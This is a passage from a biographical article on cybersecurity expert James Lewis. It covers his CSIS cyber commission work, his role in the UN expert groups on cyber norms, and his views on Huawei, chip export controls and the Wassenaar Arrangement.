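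Obama rejected the commission's advice on regulation, saying in the May 2009 speech, "My administration will not dictate security standards for private companies." He did not create the National Office for Cyberspace either.

The commission reviewed the results in CSIS's *Cybersecurity Two Years Later* (2011) and concluded that the country was still unprepared. It blamed competing crises, agencies protecting their territory, and a belief that the Internet had to stay unregulated to produce new ideas. Some Internet companies had lobbied against stronger measures during the 60-day review, and the hackers who broke into Google later hacked one of them too.

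CSIS convened a second group to advise the president who would take office in 2017. McCaul was again a cochair, with Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and two former officials, and Lewis again directed the work. In *From Awareness to Action*, the group repeated the call for central leadership from the White House. In January 2021, Congress passed a law creating a White House office led by a national cyber director, whom the Senate must confirm. This came close to what the commission had proposed 12 years earlier, though by then many others had argued for it.

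### Was it the first national strategy?

CEPA credits Lewis with drafting "the first comprehensive national strategy for cybersecurity". This presumably means the 2008 report, since his biographies mention no other document that fits. The federal government had already published its *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003. Lewis told *Frontline* that month that it had shrunk from a 300-page "cookbook" of practical measures into a broad statement of goals, because officials did not know how far to regulate private companies. The commission later called the 2003 strategy "feckless".

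Lewis directed an influential proposal for a national strategy, which is a considerable achievement but not the one CEPA described. The commission's report was advice from a private institute, and one of its main recommendations was that the president should write a national strategy. In January 2011 the commission complained that the United States still lacked an integrated one. There is some case for CEPA's wording, since the 2003 strategy was arguably not comprehensive and the commission covered diplomacy and military doctrine much more fully than earlier policy had.

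### How the UN expert groups worked

CSIS acknowledged in 2011 that the United States had blocked discussion of cybersecurity at the United Nations for years. Russia had raised the subject there in 1998, and American officials suspected it wanted a treaty that would limit American capabilities and justify censorship. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) became the main forum for the subject.

The General Assembly creates a GGE by resolution. Between 15 and 25 governments, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council, each name an expert, usually a diplomat. The experts meet in private for several week-long sessions and try to write a report. Every expert has to accept the whole text, so a single government can block it. The report goes to the General Assembly and is not binding, although states can cite it as something that the United States, Russia and China all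 accepted. The first group on information security ended in 2005 without a report.

The second group succeeded in 2010 under a Russian chair. Its short report recommended further talks on norms, measures to build confidence between states, exchanges of information about national laws and help for poorer countries. The Obama administration wanted more than this and, according to the White House, aimed to build understanding of how international law applied to conflict in cyberspace.

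The 2013 group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The Charter restricts the use of force and recognizes a right of self-defense, so the agreement undercut the idea that cyberspace had no rules. Russia and China obtained a statement that state sovereignty also applies in cyberspace. The experts also agreed that governments must not use proxies, such as criminal hackers, to commit internationally wrongful acts.

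In 2015 a group of 20 experts added 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these, a state should not:

- knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
- damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents.

Under other norms, states should help one another after attacks, protect the supply chain for technology products, report software flaws responsibly and respect human rights online. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report. The experts listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from the law of armed conflict, but did not say plainly that this law applied.

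That gap contributed to the next group's failure in June 2017, when its 25 experts could not agree on a report. The main disputes were over self-defense, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert argued that the proposed text would legitimize military action in cyberspace. The American expert, Michele Markoff, accused some participants of retreating from what earlier groups had accepted.

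The General Assembly then set up two rival bodies. Russia had proposed one, a working group open to every member, and the United States had proposed the other, another GGE. Both bodies reached agreement in 2021. The GGE explained how states could carry out each of the 11 norms and stated that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during armed conflicts.

### Lewis's part in the reports

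Biographies of Lewis differ on his role in these groups. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace calls him rapporteur for the 2010, 2013 and 2015 groups, and the World Economic Forum calls him their adviser. RUSI describes him as a senior adviser to four groups, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls him both rapporteur and adviser to four. CEPA says he drafted the three reports at the direction of the chairs.

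CEPA's version is the most informative and fits how the groups worked. Markoff, a State Department official, represented the United States. Lewis served as a consultant through the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which supported the chairs. A consultant could suggest wording, but governments decided whether to accept it. The fourth group was probably the one that failed in 2017, which would explain why some biographies count three successful reports and others four groups.

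Lewis continued to work on norms outside the UN. He led unofficial talks with Chinese experts, and he and Charney were members of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a private body of former officials and specialists. In 2019 the commission proposed further norms, including one against damaging the "public core" of the Internet, the basic systems that everyone's connection depends on.

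### Do voluntary norms restrain anyone?

Russia's expert accepted the 2015 report, and the Ukrainian blackout happened within months of it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the blackout and NotPetya. Critics concluded that governments agree to norms and then ignore them.

The commission that Lewis directed had answered an early form of this objection in 2008, when skeptics said that norms would restrict the United States while other countries carried on as before. The commission replied that norms against weapons of mass destruction had restricted American freedom of action very little, and that a state that breaks a norm risks embarrassment. It did not expect embarrassment to be enough, so it wanted Congress to authorize sanctions against countries that launched cyber attacks or harbored cybercriminals. In 2011 it complained that there were still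 few consequences for either. On this view, norms define the conduct that governments should punish, and they have failed so far largely because governments have not punished it.

This reply gives a reason for writing the norms, but their success then depends on something the UN groups could not provide. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organizations after 2015, but the attacks continued. The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is also weaker than the commission suggested, because a nuclear test is hard to hide, whereas a government can deny a cyber attack and leave others arguing about the evidence. The 11 norms do not prohibit espionage, which Lewis had considered the greater danger since 2002.

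## Technology competition with China, AI and his present posts

Lewis also wrote about Chinese technology during his years with the UN groups. He published a report on China's information technology industry in 2007 and returned to the subject often after 2018, as Washington began to restrict what American companies could sell to Chinese ones. Much of this later work deals with how to hold back a rival without doing more damage to one's own industry, a problem he knew from licensing.

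### Talks with Chinese experts

Lewis led a long-running dialogue with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute in Beijing. His CSIS and RUSI biographies describe him as still leading it and call it a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks among private experts. His CEPA biography uses the past tense and calls it Track 1.5, which would mean that officials also took part. It adds that the talks covered cybersecurity and espionage. None of the three biographies mentions a result, which is not unusual for such talks.

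His published views on bargaining with Beijing became gloomier. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack companies for commercial gain. In a submission to BIS, which CSIS published as *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, Lewis said that by 2019 China was ignoring that agreement. He still thought talks could work, because China depended on advanced Western technology and the United States could use access to it as leverage. He wanted China to change its trade practices and said the goal was "not to defeat or contain China".

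Two years later he had largely given up on this. In another submission to the Commerce Department, *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (2021), he wrote that agreements with China on trade or cybersecurity were not worth pursuing for the time being. He argued that China would probably not honor them without strong verification and the backing of other countries, and that it had failed to meet its World Trade Organization commitments for more than two decades. If China was not going to change its behavior, technology controls could no longer win much in negotiations. Lewis now recommended more of them because they could still slow China down.

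### Huawei and 5G

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks were the first big test of how far the allies would go. Four companies dominated the market for core network equipment: Ericsson and Nokia from Europe, and Huawei and ZTE from China. In *How 5G Will Shape Innovation and Security*, a CSIS primer from December 2018, Lewis compared buying from Huawei to being burgled by the person who built your house, who knows the layout and may have kept a key. Network equipment stays connected to its manufacturer, which sends it software updates, usually without the operator's knowledge. Huawei could therefore deliver secure equipment and introduce a weakness a month later, which an inspection on arrival would not catch.

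Huawei was difficult to refuse because its networks cost 20 to 30 percent less than its competitors' and its access to government money let it offer generous loans. A country that refused Huawei was in effect paying extra for security, and Lewis expected economic ministries to object. He wanted the United States to persuade other countries to pay, and to work out how to communicate safely over Huawei networks in those that would not. In May 2019 he testified on 5G before the Senate Judiciary Committee, as the National Security Archive records.

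He was more cautious about cutting off Huawei's own supplies. The 2018 primer noted that American trade restrictions had already accelerated China's efforts to build its own 5G industry. By 2021 he had settled on a compromise that would let Huawei keep buying American chips for 3G and older networks but not for 5G. Washington could allow some sales of 4G chips in return for cooperation on China from allies such as Germany, which was still installing 4G equipment.

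### Which chip controls he favored

Lewis's paper *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, which CSIS launched in February 2019, is skeptical about Chinese industrial policy. After 40 years of investment and espionage, China still could not make advanced chips. Only 16 percent of the chips it used came from factories in China, and Chinese firms made half of those. The government wanted to reach 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and planned to spend $118 billion over five years. Lewis thought that much of the money would keep inefficient firms alive. He worried more that subsidized Chinese production could take revenue from the foreign companies whose research moved the industry forward.

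The Semiconductor Industry Association and Microsoft helped fund the series in which the paper appeared, and an executive from the association spoke at the launch. Chip companies wanted to keep selling to China, but the funding does not seem to have determined Lewis's conclusions. He later recommended limits on sales of chipmaking equipment that would reduce American suppliers' business in their largest market.

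Lewis explained most fully which controls he considered useful in his 2019 submission to BIS. He wanted the government to restrict production equipment, intellectual property and know-how, and to review any joint venture between a Chinese company and a firm developing an emerging technology. He thought it should generally leave finished commercial products alone. His example was Kuka, a German robot maker that a Chinese company had bought. In his view, selling Kuka's robots to Chinese factories would have been acceptable, but selling the company gave China technology it had not been able to get before. He also opposed controls on basic research and thought the United States gained more than it lost from Chinese students and engineers.

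For technologies too new to define precisely, he suggested a "catch-all" control on any item going to certain Chinese users, chiefly military and security bodies, whatever its technical specifications. This was notable from a former licensing official, because export control had long relied on exact thresholds, like the computer speeds he had discussed with the Cox Committee. He acknowledged that a catch-all might cover too much and wanted the list of users kept narrow. In a report published that September, *Emerging Technologies and Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China*, he likewise recommended incremental controls and argued that openness made the United States stronger.

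In the tougher 2021 submission, Lewis wrote that "the general direction for policy should be increased export restrictions" and called chipmaking equipment a chokepoint. American companies had about half the world market and Japanese companies a quarter, with the Dutch firm ASML among the rest, and China had few other sources of the most advanced machines. He recommended blocking exports of those machines, allowing exports of older generations for the time being, and compensating American suppliers with subsidies and research programs. The United States would need Japan and Europe to do the same, because their companies would otherwise be tempted to take the lost sales. He expected Japan to agree and Europe to hesitate.

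Lewis had changed his mind on two points. In early 2019 he had said that Chinese chipmakers' main difficulty was a lack of experience, not equipment. He had also told BIS that protecting America's commercial position was not a proper reason for export controls. Yet in 2021 he asked whether the United States should let its companies help China build a competing industry, which is at least partly a commercial question.

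### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration issued chip export controls that went further than Lewis had proposed. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the rules stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. They also cut off design tools, chipmaking equipment and the components China would need to make such equipment itself. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, another CSIS paper.

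Lewis replied in *The End of Export Controls*, a CSIS commentary from about 2023. He supported the equipment controls, which Washington had coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, and said they had set China back years. He opposed the chip controls. He argued that Chinese manufacturers would rather buy American chips but that Chinese ones were "good enough", so a ban mainly gave Beijing a reason to spend more on its own industry. He advised selling chips to China while withholding the means of making them.

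He supported this with four cases. In the 1980s, strict controls on machine tools drove most American toolmakers out of business. Controls on satellites led European manufacturers to replace American parts with their own. Encryption controls, which he had helped to administer, let foreign software companies displace American ones until the government relented. In the early 2000s, Washington tried to restrict China's access to high-performance computer chips, and partly as a result, China tried harder to make them.

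The first three cases are good evidence that controls can damage the country that imposes them. The computer chip case is the closest to the 2022 rules, but it supports his argument less well. By his own account in 2019, China's extra effort had still not produced advanced chips. He also wrote in 2021 that an American decision on whether to sell chips was "irrelevant" to China's program, because China would continue it either way. If that was right, the 2022 ban cannot have affected Chinese ambitions as much as he later claimed.

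Greg Allen, who also works at CSIS, argued for strict controls before a Senate subcommittee in late 2025. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said computing power was almost certainly America's largest advantage in AI, and that without the ban the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

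Allen agreed with Lewis that the equipment controls mattered most. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an advanced lithography machine in 2018, was never able to take delivery, and remained stuck for years at the 7-nanometer generation of chips. But Allen disputed the idea that controls speed up Chinese progress. China had come to dominate solar cells and had advanced rapidly in electric cars without US restrictions on either. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls. Allen accepted that American actions had made China want independence more, but argued that this did not make the machines any easier to build.

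He also asked senators to imagine selling nuclear submarines to China, which would buy them, copy them and keep financing its own shipyards. The comparison works fairly well for chipmaking equipment but not for chips, because a buyer can learn much less about how to make a chip from a finished one. Lewis had made that distinction in 2019.

Allen has a much better argument on AI itself. Lewis gave the subject one sentence in *The End of Export Controls*, saying that fears about China's use of advanced chips reflected a misunderstanding of the technology, but he did not explain the misunderstanding. He did say that buyers could substitute older chips for those covered by the earlier controls on computer chips. This is true of AI chips too, but Liang's figures suggest how much it costs, which matters when a single data center needs hundreds of thousands of chips at $25,000 or more each.

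Lewis's worry about American companies has held up better. *Balancing the Ledger*, a CSIS assessment of the controls, found that they had limited China's access to essential equipment but that American firms were also losing market share and, as a result, revenue for research. Chinese companies also get around the controls. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule aimed at foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report to BIS. Four years after the first controls, BIS still thought that Chinese companies would go to some trouble to use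 American chips, which is hard to reconcile with the view that their own are good enough.

### The American retreat from Wassenaar

The United States had negotiated the equipment controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists can change only if every member agrees. Russia is still a member, so it can block additions. In 2024 several members began adopting their own controls on critical technologies, and in September BIS set up a framework for coordinating controls among smaller groups of countries, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

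The second Trump administration was impatient with allied forums in general. On March 27, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his staff that Wassenaar was "less effective and less relevant" and that the bureau should put fewer resources into it. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, obtained a recording and reported his remarks in *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties*. Kessler estimated the American lead over China at 18 to 36 months and did not want to spend 12 of those months in meetings. BIS was also ending its work in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, whose name he compared to a curse word. He said Washington would decide which controls it wanted from its allies and then "go and get it". A month earlier, he had told the Senate that international cooperation was an important part of effective controls.

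Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, objected that allies who felt bullied would move closer to China, Export Compliance Daily reported that May. They recommended small coalitions of the countries that lead in each technology. Tobias Ackermann, a German trade lawyer, told the same publication that less coordination would produce a more fragmented system.

In March 2026 Export Compliance Daily reported that the BIS chief wanted to limit American participation in Wassenaar. It cited both Lewis and William Reinsch, who had run the bureau when Lewis worked there. In 2019 Lewis had told BIS that agreement in Wassenaar was desirable but that a lack of agreement was no excuse for doing nothing. He thought coordination among five or six countries might be enough for AI or quantum computing, and he cited an earlier agreement between the United States and Japan on high-performance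 computers as a model.

Lewis's view of Wassenaar's limits was close to Kessler's, but his view of how to treat allies was much closer to that of Meeks and Lofgren. Kessler's plan to decide before consulting allies and seek their agreement afterward resembles the American approach of 1993, which every ally rejected. The United States has more leverage now, because BIS can require licenses for some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Meeks and Lofgren warned that overusing this power would encourage other countries to remove American suppliers from their supply chains, which is also Lewis's point about satellites.

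Wassenaar has kept working in the meantime. The export control regimes made modest updates to their lists in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. In September 2026 the European Union added chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to its own list, partly to reflect those decisions, The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. Washington's tone may be changing too. In July 2026 a nominee to oversee export controls promised to work closely with allies, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls*.

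### What he has said about AI

Lewis has said little about AI safety, meaning how to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. He writes about AI mainly as an area of competition between countries.

In 2019 he told BIS that AI was still close to basic research. Many of its algorithms were public, and its researchers were spread across Britain, Canada, Israel, China and the United States. He argued that closing off American research would slow it down and help other countries. He also saw no unacceptable risk in selling Chinese smart-car makers graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems. His description of AI was reasonable at the time, but it fits less well now that progress depends so heavily on hardware. Allen expected just five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026.

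In January 2025 Lewis took part in a panel on the Biden administration's proposed AI export rules, and in July he joined another on requiring AI chips to report their location, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that hosted both. CSIS also lists him as a contributor to its July reactions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, CEPA asked its fellows what to expect from the summit and published their answers as *AI Safety*, by Lewis, Elly Rostoum and colleagues. Lewis expected no breakthrough and saw the meeting as a way to manage rivalry, with each side pressing for concessions while making as few as possible. He thought Xi would want recognition as an equal, and the Americans would want to follow up on China's earlier promises, "none of which have particularly come to fruition".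 Lewis did not discuss AI safety, but his co-authors wrote about the prospects for an AI agreement and the danger of losing control of the technology.

### Present posts and recent work

On May 1, 2026, CEPA announced Lewis's appointment as a distinguished fellow in its Tech Policy Program. He said he looked forward to working on rethinking the American relationship with Europe and stopping what he called China's "aggressive restructuring of global affairs".

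He remains at CSIS as a non-resident senior adviser in its Economic Security and Technology Department. He was still a senior vice president there when he wrote *The End of Export Controls*, so he probably gave up that job between 2023 and the spring of 2026. RUSI also describes him as a senior adviser, although its heading for him still gives his old title. He also sits on the advisory board of RUSI's Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour and, according to CEPA, on the board of a communications company.

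His recent reports for CSIS are mostly about how allies can defend their networks together. In September 2025 he and Julia Brock published *Mutual Defense in Cyberspace*, on joint attribution, in which several governments publicly identify the state behind an attack. *Active Cyber Defense in the Korean Context* followed in March 2026, and that May he contributed to a longer CSIS report on a cyber alliance between the United States and South Korea.
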